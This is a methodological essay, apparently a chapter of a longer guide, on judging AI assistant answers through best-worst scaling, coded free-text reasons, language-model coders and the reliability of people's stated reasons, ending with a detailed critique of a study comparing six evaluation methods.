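*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* includes a table of this kind, although participants chose only a favourite AI advisor, not a worst one. The code "balanced / fair" applied to 18 people. Eleven preferred the advisor that recommended the decision their own values favoured but argued for it from a competing value. Five preferred the one that argued from their values for the opposite decision, and two preferred the one that matched them on both. People may have called an advisor balanced because it combined something they agreed with and something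 they didn't. But 18 people is a small sample, and the code records how they explained their choice, which may differ from its cause.

### Radiology answers and the people who wrote nothing

*Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams* (Jankowski, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) is a larger example, though it used ratings instead of best-worst scaling. In hospital waiting rooms in Switzerland, the United States and Lebanon, 328 patients each read two answers to one question about medical radiation. One was from an official website and the other from ChatGPT (the old GPT-3.5 model), and the patients did not know which was which. They rated both answers from 1 to 7 and could comment on how to improve each one. Average satisfaction was 5.7 for ChatGPT and 4.8 for the websites.

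Of the 328 patients, 139 wrote comments. The researchers divided these into 287 units with one idea each, and sorted the units with a mixture of inductive codes and categories based on the rating questions. A second coding of a random sample of 46 produced a kappa of 0.86. These are the totals and some of the codes:

| | ChatGPT | Official websites |
|---|---|---|
| All praise | 42 | 20 |
| All complaints | 82 | 143 |
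| Too superficial | 10 | 57 |
| Too long | 16 | 1 |
| Unclear | 30 | 28 |
| Impersonal | 6 | 19 |
| No sources given | 8 | 10 |

The codes explain the ratings better than the totals do. Patients complained about unclear writing and missing sources about equally often for ChatGPT and the websites. The big difference was in depth. Patients often found the websites' answers superficial and sometimes found ChatGPT's too long; one ChatGPT answer was nine times as long as the website's. The organisations that run the websites could learn from the codes to add detail to their pages, which they could not have learned from a difference of 0.9 points in satisfaction.

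Of the patients, 189, or 58 per cent, wrote nothing. Patients called the official answers too superficial 57 times. If each remark came from a different patient, that is 41 per cent of those who commented but only 17 per cent of all patients. If all 189 who wrote nothing felt the same way, the share would be 75 per cent of all patients. The comments alone can't narrow the range of 17 to 75 per cent. The true share could lie outside it, because one patient may have made the complaint twice, and others may have agreed but commented on something else.

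The comments probably give too negative a picture. Even for ChatGPT, complaints outnumbered praise by almost two to one, although patients were mostly satisfied with its answers. The researchers had asked how the answers could be improved, so satisfied patients had little reason to comment. This affects both answers, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the totals for either one. The comparison could still be biased, because patients who strongly disliked the official answer may have been the most likely to comment.

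Jankowski and colleagues checked whether the comments matched the ratings, which came from all 328 patients. For each answer, they subtracted the complaints from the praise and divided by the total, much as a best-worst score does with picks. The difference between the two answers on this index correlated at 0.91 with the difference in satisfaction. This is reassuring, but the correlation is based on only five questions, with a confidence interval of 0.15 to 0.99. A more direct check would compare the ratings of patients who commented with the ratings of those who did not.

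Even when a best-worst study requires a reason for every pick, some people will give one that explains nothing, such as "better tone" for the answer they picked as best on tone. The researcher should give these explanations their own code, "no specific reason", and report how many there are. If they make up 60 of the 144 explanations, the other codes describe only the remaining 84. Leaving the 60 out of the total would make every other reason look more common than it was.

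### Language models as coders

A person can code 144 short explanations in a day or so, but coding them twice or coding thousands takes much longer. Language models can do this in minutes. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, published in November 2026, used Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.5 to code all 95 of its explanations. Claude Opus 5.5 had also written the codebook. The researchers kept a code for an explanation if at least two of the three models had assigned it. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders, was 0.96 overall and at least 0.93 for each code except "general quality", where it was 0.67, probably because that code is vague.

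A kappa of 0.96 shows that the three models applied the codebook in almost the same way, but not that they interpreted the participants correctly. A participant who writes "it just made sense to me" could mean that the advice was logical or that it matched what they already thought, which are separate codes in that study. If all three models choose "logical reasoning", they agree perfectly but may all be wrong. Checking their choices against the codebook can't correct this, because one of the models wrote the codebook.

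Agreement is most misleading when coders tend to make the same mistakes. If three coders are each right about 80 per cent of explanations and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, and a majority will be wrong in about 10 per cent. If they all make the same errors, they will agree every time, but the majority will be wrong in 20 per cent of cases, no better than a single coder. Models from the same company, or trained on similar texts, probably share more errors than three people with different backgrounds would. As with best-worst picks, running one model several times tests only its consistency.

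The best evidence on this comes from Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*. Three trained people and five language models applied 72 codes to 2,560 messages that educators had sent to an AI platform. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of codes that two coders both gave a message by the number that either of them gave. If one coder chose "cold" and "too long" and the other "cold" and "talks down", the overlap would be one third. These were the averages, with a range for pairs of models:

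| Who was compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.52 |
| A person and a model | 0.30 |
| Two models | 0.37 to 0.68 |

Liu and colleagues also showed pairs of code sets to an education expert who did not know where they came from. When the expert had a preference between a person's codes and a model's, it was for the person's in 51.5 per cent of cases and the model's in 48.5 per cent. The models' codes often differed from the people's but were not worse on average, so treating the human codes as correct would make the models look worse than they were.

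This average combines very different results. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders in 59 per cent of cases but Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 37 per cent, so a different choice of models would have changed the overall result. Results varied even more between codes. For "tiered scaffolding", which means adapting support to pupils' different levels, the expert endorsed 86 per cent of the human coders' uses and 27 per cent of the models' where only one side had applied the code. For skills in English language arts, the figures were 30 per cent for the human coders and 61 per cent for the models, although the human coders had agreed with one another fairly well on that code. Liu and colleagues conclude that the human coders shared a habit of applying it too narrowly, so agreement between people can also be misleading.

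There was only one expert, however, and another might have sided with the human coders. The figures for individual codes are also rough, because half of the codes had 18 or fewer disputed cases. And preferring one set of codes to another doesn't make it a good set. The expert could reject both sets, but only instead of choosing one.

Earlier work by Parfenova and colleagues supports the same conclusion for codes that coders invent themselves. Three experts wrote labels for 15 sentences, then rated one another's labels, labels from six small, now outdated models, and reference labels that other coders had agreed on. The experts often rated human labels that differed from the reference above model labels that were closer to it, so similarity to the reference was a poor guide to what they considered a good label.

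In a small study, the researcher can code all the explanations by hand and use a language model as a second coder. The model should get the same codebook and the same shuffled list, without the assistants' names. The researcher then reviews every disagreement, as with a human second coder, and a random sample of the agreements, preferably with someone who has not seen the codes. If several models did the coding, this sample should include cases where they were unanimous, because an error they all share won't show up as a disagreement.

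## Whether people's stated reasons match their choices

In the invented study, participants called A cold in 14 of the 28 sets where they picked it as worst on tone. If A's developers conclude that participants would pick a warmer A as worst less often, they are assuming that the participants knew why they picked A and wrote down the real reason. Careful coding doesn't test this assumption, because two coders can agree perfectly on what a participant wrote even if the participant was mistaken about why they picked A.

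### Reasons for choosing between identical stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often cannot observe what caused their own judgments, and instead name a cause that seems plausible. In one experiment, 52 passers-by said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The four pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer suggested it.

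The stocking task closely resembles picking the best of four similar AI answers. Nisbett and Wilson list knit, sheerness and weave as plausible-sounding reasons for liking stockings. A researcher could sort such explanations into clear codes, but a manufacturer who improved the weave in response would be changing something that had not affected people's choices. Rotating the answers on the screen stops position from favouring one assistant, but participants who are swayed by position will still give some other reason.

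People also blame things that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson showed students a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise did not detectably change their ratings of the film, but 55 per cent of them said it had lowered at least one rating.

Another experiment suggests where such explanations come from. Participants read the file of a woman applying for a job as a counsellor, and the researchers varied five facts about her, such as whether she had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her and estimated how much each fact had affected their ratings. The correlation between the estimated and real effects was 0.94 for ratings of her intelligence but -0.31 for ratings of how much they liked her. A second group, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would affect them, and their guesses were about as accurate as the participants'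 estimates. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups had relied on the same common beliefs about what makes someone seem intelligent or likeable.

These correlations are rough because each covers only five facts. Other psychologists also objected to the statistical tests. They reanalyzed the data and found that participants did have some access to their own reasons.

### Defending a choice they had not made

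In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13 per cent of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26 per cent when swaps they reported only afterwards are included. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness".

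The explanations for the swapped photographs were as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices. Some participants cited features that only the rejected face had, so these cannot have been the reasons for their choice. Others described the face they had chosen, even though they were holding the other one. A researcher running a best-worst study therefore can't identify the true explanations by looking for the most specific or confident ones.

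Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had confirmed that the effect was real, which counts against the possibility that participants noticed the swaps but were afraid to say so. Hall (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, reports similar results for jam and tea, which suggests that the effect isn't just due to people looking at faces carelessly. Participants tasted or smelled the product a second time before explaining their choice, but they detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. According to *Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making*, many people miss such swaps even when researchers take attention and engagement into account.

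Choice blindness experiments show that people can invent convincing reasons for their choices, but not that they usually do. When participants received the photograph they had actually chosen, their reasons may have been accurate. The experiments do suggest a drawback to asking for reasons while the answers are still on the screen, because people can reread the answer they picked and find new reasons to like it. Asking later is probably worse, since by then people have forgotten some of what they noticed.

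### When people do know their reasons

Nisbett and Wilson expect people's reports of their reasons to be accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, few other plausible causes are present, and little time has passed. For their studies, they chose situations in which they expected people to make mistakes, although they admit that their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports.

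A philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. On this view, someone in the stocking experiment could be aware of deciding without knowing that position had influenced the decision. This may be a good defence of introspection, but it doesn't help A's developers much, because they want to know what would cause people to pick differently.

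*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence that people can report such causes. In three studies, participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described in a table with nine features, such as size or the quality of the plot. They then reported how much they had cared about each feature. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much each feature had mattered, and compared these estimates with the reports. The average correlation between the two was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and their average prediction was 0.44.

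Morris and colleagues also showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them for estimating the weights accurately, but their estimates were clearly worse than the participant's own. This makes it unlikely that participants were only repeating common beliefs or working backwards from their choices. About half of the participants in the studies of homes had used a single feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations remained high when they were excluded (0.75 and 0.82).

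An AI answer is a harder case because no table lists its warmth, length and clarity. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of features presented less explicitly. They also told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, and a researcher could easily do the same in a best-worst study. Participants' accuracy varied from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured reliably predicted it. A researcher with eight participants therefore has no simple way to tell whose reasons to trust.

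Some reasons still deserve more trust than others. If a participant writes that D never mentions letting the wax harden, when the other three answers do, that is a plausible reason for picking D as worst on quality. Seeing four answers side by side should make the omission easier to notice, although Nisbett and Wilson expect people to overlook things that are missing. Participants are much less likely to report that C seemed friendly only because it came after A.

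### Urgent emails and difficult emails

*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* compares reasons with choices in a task closer to everyday AI use. Its 50 participants judged emails they might have to write, not answers from an assistant. They saw two situations at a time and picked the one for which they would rather have an AI draft the email. The researchers varied whether the email was urgent, whether it took much effort to write, whether the sender was important and whether the request was routine. These were the results for urgency and effort:

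| | Urgency | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with choices | about 0 | 0.60 |
| Reasons given during the choices | 20.3% | 14.7% (complex), 12.8% (too simple to need AI) |
| Reflections afterwards | 66% | 32% |
| Average rank afterwards (1 = most important) | 2.06 | 2.18 |

*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* reports that participants mentioned urgency most often and ranked it first, but that it had no overall effect on their choices. This supports a weaker conclusion than the complete inversion of preferences the paper describes. Urgency and effort had almost the same average rank, and the survey question was about how important each feature was for an email "worth drafting", with no mention of AI. Someone could sensibly answer that urgent emails are the most worth drafting and still want help mainly with the difficult ones.

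Urgency was the most frequent code in the reasons people gave while choosing, partly because the codebook split effort across several codes. Two of these, "complex" and "too simple to need AI", are both about how hard the email would be to write, and together they account for up to 27.5 per cent of the reasons. The reasons people gave while choosing therefore matched their choices better than the ranking of codes suggests.

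The rise from 20.3 to 66 per cent also overstates the shift towards urgency. Participants mentioned about one theme per reason during the choices but 2.8 per reflection, so almost any theme would have become more common. As a share of all themes mentioned, urgency rose only from about 20 to 23 per cent.

The correlation of zero is uncertain as well, because it is based on only 16 email situations. The true correlation could be anywhere from about -0.5 to 0.5. Urgency may also have had opposite effects that cancelled out. Some people might want help with urgent emails to save time, while others might prefer to write them themselves because a mistake would be serious. Both groups could truthfully give urgency as their reason.

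The researchers also tested how well the two kinds of evidence predicted choices. Weights based on the survey rankings predicted 57.7 per cent of the choices correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for equal weights and 61.3 per cent for weights based on the choices themselves. The choice-based weights therefore got about 27 more choices right out of 750 than the survey-based weights. People's reports were a poor guide here, but weights reflecting what had driven their choices on average did only slightly better.

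### What caregivers called important

The second study, *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots* (Huang, 2026), surveyed 191 people who look after children about actual answers from GPT-4o, now an old model. Before seeing any answers, they rated the importance of eight properties. Each person then read six answers to questions about childhood infections and rated each answer from 1 to 5 on the same properties and on overall satisfaction. This produced 1,146 evaluations of 160 different answers.

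Huang used a regression to estimate how strongly each property predicted satisfaction when the other seven stayed the same. The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no relationship:

| Property | Importance before reading | Odds ratio for satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Highest | 1.81 |
| Credibility | Highest | 1.52 |
| Usefulness | Middle | 2.53 |
| Thoroughness (depth) | Middle | 2.15 |
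| Clarity | Middle | 1.45 |
| Comprehensiveness (breadth) | Middle | 1.05 |
| Readability and style | Low | 1.75 |
| Empathy and warmth | Lowest | 1.48 |

An odds ratio of 2.53 means one more point for usefulness multiplies the odds of a higher satisfaction rating by 2.53. If a caregiver had a 50 per cent chance of giving an answer the top rating, one more point for usefulness would raise that chance to 72 per cent, and one more for accuracy would raise it to 64 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap (1.95 to 3.27 for usefulness and 1.38 to 2.36 for accuracy), so it is not certain that usefulness was the stronger predictor.

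Caregivers rated importance before they had seen any answers, so these ratings are expectations, not explanations of a judgment. The regression weights don't directly show what caused their satisfaction either. The two measures together therefore don't establish that caregivers say they want accuracy but really want usefulness.

### Why a regression weight is not proof of cause

A regression can detect the influence of a property only if the property varies. Suppose a parent would reject any answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine. If all 100 answers in a study give the right dose, accuracy can't explain why the parent prefers some of them, and its weight will be close to zero. If the researcher adds ten answers with dangerous doses, accuracy may become the strongest predictor, even though the parent's priorities haven't changed.

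Huang's data have a milder version of this problem. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for every property, and the averages ranged only from 3.77 to 4.26. Caregivers also rated perceived accuracy, and most probably could not have recognised a subtle medical error. Accuracy may well have been the most important property to them, as they said, even though other properties did more to separate these answers.

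The same limit applies to coded reasons. If all four assistants give correct advice about the coat, few participants will mention correctness, so its absence from the table of codes doesn't mean they don't care about it.

People's overall opinion of something can also affect how they rate its specific qualities. In *The Halo Effect*, also from 1977, Nisbett and Wilson had students watch one of two interviews with the same teacher, who was friendly in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the friendly version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. Someone running a regression on these ratings could have concluded that a pleasant accent makes a teacher popular. The students who disliked him made this mistake about themselves, saying that his accent had lowered their opinion of him. Similarly, caregivers who were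 satisfied with an answer for some other reason may have given it a higher mark for usefulness.

Another problem is that the properties overlap. Comprehensiveness had almost no weight of its own, but Huang suggests that part of its effect may have been attributed to thoroughness, since both concern the amount of information. Caregivers may also have associated comprehensive answers with excessive length, and the regression can't separate these explanations.

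### Changing one feature of the answer

The most direct way to test a stated reason is to change only the feature it mentions and see whether people's picks change. Nisbett and Wilson did this with a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. They gave 152 students either the full text or a version without a description of the baby's messy crib, a description of the baby, or both. Of the students who had read about the crib, 86 per cent said that it had increased the emotional impact. But removing either description changed the average rating of the impact by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. (The death of a baby may be so upsetting that a messy crib can't add much.)

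The same design would work for A's answer about the dead dog. One participant explained a worst pick on tone by calling the answer cold and complaining that it never says what to do if the child asks where the dog is now. The researcher can write a version with a sentence of sympathy, one with the missing advice and one with both. Each participant sees one of the four versions, next to the same answers from B, C and D. With 40 new participants per version, the results might look like this:

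| Version of A's answer | Picked as worst on tone |
|---|---|
| Original | 20 of 40 |
| Sympathy added | 10 of 40 |
| Advice added | 19 of 40 |
| Both added | 9 of 40 |

Participants picked the versions without sympathy as worst 39 times out of 80 and the versions with it 19 times out of 80. The drop is 25 percentage points, with an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval of 11 to 39, so coldness did hurt A's results. Adding the advice reduced worst picks only from 30 to 28 out of 80. This is weak evidence for the second reason, although the confidence interval includes drops of up to 17 points. The advice might matter much more for picks on quality, but the researcher would have to test that separately.

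Adding sympathy also makes the answer longer, so length could explain the change. In this example it probably doesn't, because adding the advice also made the answer longer and had little effect. Shortening an answer without changing anything else is harder, since it often removes information. Someone who doesn't know the study's purpose should check that both versions recommend the same steps. Huang's answers came in four styles, including a brief one and an empathetic one, but the styles differed in tone, length and density at once, so comparing them would not have shown which of these mattered.

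The researcher also has to turn the code into the right edit to the answer. Of 415 negative comments from caregivers in Huang's study, 116 complained about a lack of detail and 120 about excessive length. Those who wanted more detail often meant something specific, such as when to see a doctor, where the information came from or why the advice made sense. If a researcher tested "not enough detail" by adding general background, participants might not pick the edited answer more often, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that they had misreported their reasons.

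An edit can also please some people and annoy others. Eighteen of Huang's caregivers rejected any show of empathy from an AI, and some called it fake or patronising, while others found it reassuring. If adding a sentence of sympathy to A causes as many worst picks as it prevents, the total stays the same even though the sentence affected many people. Counting best picks as well as worst picks helps reveal this. Even when the total changes, the test shows only that the feature affects picks in general. It can't show that every participant who wrote "cold" was right about the reason for their own pick, or that the warmer answer is better.

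A smaller version of this test is possible with twelve participants. Six see the warmer version of A's answers to three of the six questions and the original answers to the other three, and the other six see the reverse. This gives 36 sets with each version, and nobody sees two versions of the same answer.

The researcher can check the stated reasons against features that are easy to measure. For example, a participant who often complains that answers are too long should tend to pick the longer answers as worst, even in sets where they gave a different reason. The researcher can also ask a few people who have not seen the answers to guess why someone might dislike an assistant's tone. If coding their guesses produces much the same table as coding the participants' reasons, those reasons may reflect common beliefs about AI assistants more than the answers themselves.

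## A study that compared six methods on the same AI answers

In a 2025 study, Popp and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Integrated Circuits in Germany compared six methods of judging the same AI answers. Four were scoring methods, including best-worst scaling, and the other two were comment boxes and interviews. Five of the 20 participants used each scoring method. The appendices give the scores of every text, and those scores don't support several of the study's conclusions.

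### One question and eight texts

The study simulated a workplace assistant that answers questions from an organisation's intranet. The researchers gave four language models a short passage about listening tests and asked why such tests are conducted. The answer, which was in the passage, is to evaluate audio quality, for example of a new technology. The researchers chose the models, all now long superseded, in March 2024 to cover a wide range of ability. On a public leaderboard at the time, GPT-4 was first, Llama 2 was 11th, Mistral 7B was 19th and Luminous Base was 31st.

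Participants saw only two of each model's 20 answers, a hand-picked good one and a bad one found with a similarity score. These are the eight texts and their results:

| Text | Content | Best-worst total | Average rating (1 to 5) | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luminous, good | Answer of 27 words | 31 | 4.22 | 0.918 |
| Mistral, good | Answer of 45 words | 30 | 4.02 | 0.932 |
| Llama, good | Answer of 54 words | 29 | 4.18 | 0.916 |
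| GPT-4, good | Answer of 49 words | 25 | 3.98 | 0.942 |
| GPT-4, bad | Answer of 76 words | 19 | 3.90 | 0.840 |
| Mistral, bad | The same line over and over | -36 | 1.42 | 0.527 |
| Llama, bad | Stray scores and an answer to a different question | -44 | 1.60 | 0.685 |
| Luminous, bad | The letters A to E | -54 | 1.40 | 0.242 |

A text's best-worst total is the number of times it was picked as best minus the number of times it was picked as worst, summed over five participants and two criteria, honesty and comprehensibility. If every text appeared equally often, the highest possible total was 70. GPT-4's "bad" text is a usable answer, so five of the eight texts are usable and three are broken.

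The other groups judged ten criteria: honesty, comprehensibility and four parts of each. One group rated every text from 1 to 5, another answered yes, no or "I don't know" for each criterion, and a third compared all 28 pairs of texts. Each group consisted of five different people, so differences between the methods' results could also come from differences between the people.

### How far picks and ratings agreed

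Best-worst scaling and the ratings put 26 of the 28 pairs of texts in the same order. But 15 of those pairs set a usable text against a broken one, and almost any method would rank a real answer above the letters A to E. The two methods agreed on 11 of the other 13 pairs. If both groups had ordered the usable texts at random, and the broken ones too, they would have agreed this closely only about 4 per cent of the time. So the two groups probably shared a view of which usable texts were better.

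That view may have been that shorter answers are better. Among the five usable texts, the shorter one had the higher best-worst total in nine of the ten pairs. The Luminous answer, which does little more than repeat the passage, came first, and GPT-4's 76-word answer came last. Popp and colleagues also noticed that concise texts beat GPT-4's wordier ones.

This could be a simple preference for brevity, but it could also be a sound judgment of quality. GPT-4's longest answer includes details about manufacturers and customers, which are not in the passage. Honesty in this study included keeping to the passage, and the rating group gave this answer 2.8 for honesty, compared with 3.8 or more for the other four. Five usable texts are too few to tell how much participants minded the length and how much they minded the additions.

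The broken texts also received nearly all of the worst picks. For comprehensibility, five participants judged 14 sets each, which makes 70 best picks and 70 worst picks. The five usable texts scored 18, 14, 14, 14 and 10, which add up to 70. This is possible only if they received every best pick and no worst picks. For honesty, their scores add up to 64, so only six of the 140 picks named a broken text as best or a usable text as worst.

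As a result, the worst picks showed almost nothing about how the usable texts differed. The best picks for comprehensibility didn't show much either, since random choices among the five would have given each text about 14 picks. Counting how often an assistant produces a broken answer is useful, but a set that contains one mainly tests whether participants are paying attention.

### Which model came second

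To score the models, Popp and colleagues combined the results of each model's two texts. For best-worst scaling, this gives:

| Model | Honesty | Comprehensibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12 | 32 | 44 |
| Mistral | 4 | -10 | -6 |
| Llama | -10 | -5 | -15 |
| Luminous | -6 | -17 | -23 |

Mistral came second with best-worst scaling, although the paper says that GPT-4 came first and Mistral last under every method. The abstract says, more accurately, that the ranking of the models other than GPT-4 varied considerably between methods.

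One appendix gives Luminous a total of -13 instead of -23. This must be a mistake, because best-worst totals sum to zero and these do so only with -23. Mistral comes second either way, but the mistake seems to have affected the correlation between the models' best-worst totals and their similarity scores. The paper reports a correlation of 0.33, and recalculating it with -13 gives the same value. Recalculating it with -23 gives 0.67, which is as high as the correlation for the ratings. Four models make only six pairs, so reversing one pair changes this kind of correlation by 0.33.

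The only result common to all the methods is GPT-4's first place, which depends heavily on how the researchers chose the texts. Among the four good texts, GPT-4's came last in best-worst scaling, the ratings and the paired comparisons. GPT-4 came first overall because it had the only bad text that was usable.

The bad text also counts for half of each model's score. If one in 20 of Luminous's answers were broken and the rest were as good as its good text, its average rating would be 4.08, higher than GPT-4's 3.98. GPT-4 would score higher once about 9 per cent of Luminous's answers were broken. The paper doesn't report the true share, which may well have been higher, since Luminous was a weak model even then.

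### Were the scores valid?

Popp and colleagues conclude that all four scoring methods produced valid results. Their main evidence is that the scores correlated with the similarity score, which they treat as an objective standard. To calculate it, a program turns the AI's answer and a reference answer, which the researchers took from the intranet passage, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and then compares the lists. A score close to 1 means the two texts are very similar in meaning.

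They measured the correlation with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Best-worst scaling and the similarity score put 23 of the 28 pairs in the same order, so tau is (23 - 5) / 28 = 0.64. Tau was also 0.64 for the ratings, 0.57 for the paired comparisons and 0.55 for the yes/no questions.

This test has two serious problems. First, the researchers picked texts with low similarity scores, three of which turned out to be gibberish or off the subject. People also gave these three low scores, but this part of the agreement was almost guaranteed by how the texts were picked.

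The guaranteed part is also large enough to explain most of the result. A method that could tell usable texts from broken ones but otherwise ordered them at random would, on average, get the 15 easy pairs and half of the other 13 right, for a tau of 0.54. About a third of the time, it would do at least as well as best-worst scaling and the ratings did. The paper reports low p-values for these correlations, but they only rule out that the scores and the standard were completely unrelated.

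The five usable texts form ten pairs. Best-worst scaling agreed with the similarity score on six pairs and the ratings agreed with it on five, about what would be expected by chance. But best-worst scaling and the ratings agreed with each other on nine. Either participants in both groups shared a preference that had little to do with quality, or the similarity score is a poor measure of quality.

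There are good reasons to doubt the similarity score. The Llama text that answers a different question scored 0.685, not very far below the 0.840 of a usable answer. The score also measures meaning, which has no obvious connection with how easy a text is to read. Yet the highest correlation in this test on the eight texts was for best-worst scaling on comprehensibility (0.79), where chance could easily explain the differences between the usable texts.

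The study shows that each method can identify a broken answer with only five participants, but not that any of them can identify the better of two decent answers, which comparisons of current assistants usually require. The researchers could have tested this by adding a factual error to a copy of a good answer and checking how often participants preferred the original.

### What the methods cost

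Participants received €12 an hour. Popp and colleagues recorded how long each method took, estimated how many participants it would need and multiplied the two to get the cost of comparing eight texts:

| Method | Minutes per person | Cost per person | Recommended participants | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 26 | €5.29 | 13 | €69 |
| Yes/no questions | 33 | €6.52 | 160 | €1,044 |
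| Best-worst scaling | 38 | €7.65 | 153 | €1,170 |
| Paired comparisons | 61 | €12.28 | 187 | €2,297 |

To compare the four models instead of the eight texts, the study recommends 32 participants for ratings and 285 for best-worst scaling. It concludes that ratings are the most cost-effective method.

According to the table, best-worst scaling costs 17 times as much as ratings, mainly because the recommended number of participants is almost 12 times as high. Each participant also needed about 1.4 times as long. If both methods used twelve participants, best-worst scaling would cost about €92 and ratings about €63, a small difference compared with the cost of the researcher's own time.

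The times understate how much slower best-worst scaling is than rating. Participants using best-worst scaling judged two criteria in 38 minutes, while the rating group judged ten in 26. At the same pace, judging all ten criteria with best-worst scaling would have taken more than three hours. But the times also depend on the design of the page. With the redesigned rating page that Mertsiotaki and colleagues tested, the task took 16 minutes longer on average, which is more than the 12-minute gap between ratings and best-worst scaling. The increase was mostly because participants wrote more comments.

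### Why 13 and 153 are unreliable

The recommended numbers of participants are much weaker evidence than the times. Popp and colleagues base them on effect sizes but report neither those nor the statistical tests. An effect size is commonly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Halving the effect size roughly quadruples the number of participants a study needs, so the gap between 13 and 153 would correspond to an effect about 3.4 times as large for ratings.

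Five people per method are far too few to establish such a gap. In *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments* (2019), Brysbaert calls pilot studies "next to worthless" for estimating effect sizes. He illustrates this with dozens of studies that compared the vocabulary of older and younger adults. Together they show that older adults know more words, but studies with about 20 participants produced effects from -1.5 (a strong advantage for the young) to 2.5 (an even stronger one for the old).

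The same could easily have happened here. Suppose that two texts differ by 0.4 standard deviations under both methods. Brysbaert calculates that a study in which everyone judges both texts needs 52 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference. In a group of five, chance typically shifts the estimated effect by about 0.45 (1/√5), so one group might get 0.85 and the other 0.23. The first estimate would lead to a recommendation of about 13 participants and the second to about 150, even though the two methods are equally good.

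The standard deviation is also uncertain. *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters*, a simulation study of pilots for clinical trials, suggests that at least 70 people may be necessary to estimate it precisely. Liu and Yamamoto (2026), in *How Much Should You Trust Your Power Calculation Results*, also prove that the standard estimate of the required sample size has no finite average, because it becomes enormous when a pilot finds an effect close to zero. They advise researchers to base the calculation on the smallest difference that would matter to them instead of the difference found in a pilot.

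The recommendations don't fit the study's own data either. With best-worst scaling, five people separated usable from broken texts almost perfectly, so 153 can't be necessary for that. Thirteen people would probably not be enough to distinguish usable texts with average ratings between 3.90 and 4.22. The recommended number of people was between 153 and 187 for all three methods that produce counts, and 13 only for the ratings, which produce averages. This suggests that much of the gap comes from the type of statistical test used for each kind of data.

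Popp and colleagues acknowledge that five people per method are too few to compare the models meaningfully, but consider them enough to calculate cost-effectiveness. However, the costs depend on effect sizes from the same few people, so they can't be more trustworthy than the comparison. The times give some reason to think ratings are cheaper, but the study doesn't show that they are 17 times cheaper.

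### What participants found difficult

The interviews are more informative than the scores. Each method drew a different complaint. Three of the five people who compared pairs found the task tedious or exhausting, and some started to skim. Two of the five who answered yes or no wanted options such as "partly true". People mostly liked the rating scale itself, but having to scroll back to the text frustrated all five who used it.

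The best-worst group complained less about repetition, although they saw 28 pages with four texts each. They mainly struggled to decide which text was best and which was worst, and they found it restrictive to have to choose. The texts help explain this, since three of the good answers open with the same eight words, and when a set contained several broken texts, participants had to decide which kind of nonsense was worst. Popp and colleagues think best-worst scaling was less tiring than paired comparison because it covered only two criteria, so the interviews don't show that sets of four are easier to judge than pairs.

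The criteria caused problems under every method. In the interviews, nine of 20 participants said they had trouble judging whether a text was honest. They associated honesty with emotions, which seemed out of place in a professional text, and felt they would have to know the intentions of the author, which was a language model. The researchers had defined honesty as correctness, completeness, relevance and keeping to the passage, but participants evidently still had the everyday meaning in mind. The honesty scores are therefore hard to interpret, because some participants may have judged accuracy while others judged how sincere a text sounded.

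Participants also struggled to tell some criteria apart, such as readability from fluency and comprehensibility from understandability. Many saw the passage, the question and the answer together and didn't know whether a good answer should reproduce the passage or answer the question well. One participant called this the "triangle of comparison". A sentence in the instructions could have settled it, for example that the passage was only for checking facts.

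### Written and spoken comments

Participants filled in only 66 of the 360 comment boxes, often only after a reminder. This is partly due to the study's design. Each person in the best-worst and paired-comparison groups had 28 pages, compared with eight in the other two groups, so 280 of the boxes went to people who saw the same eight texts repeatedly. By the end, a best-worst participant had seen each text about 14 times and must have had little left to say about it.

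Popp and colleagues found that people preferred talking to writing and that the interviews produced deeper insights. People wrote mostly about the quality of individual texts and how they had reached their decisions. In the interviews, they compared whole groups of texts and described their problems with the task. Speaking also let them ask for help, which some needed to complete the task.

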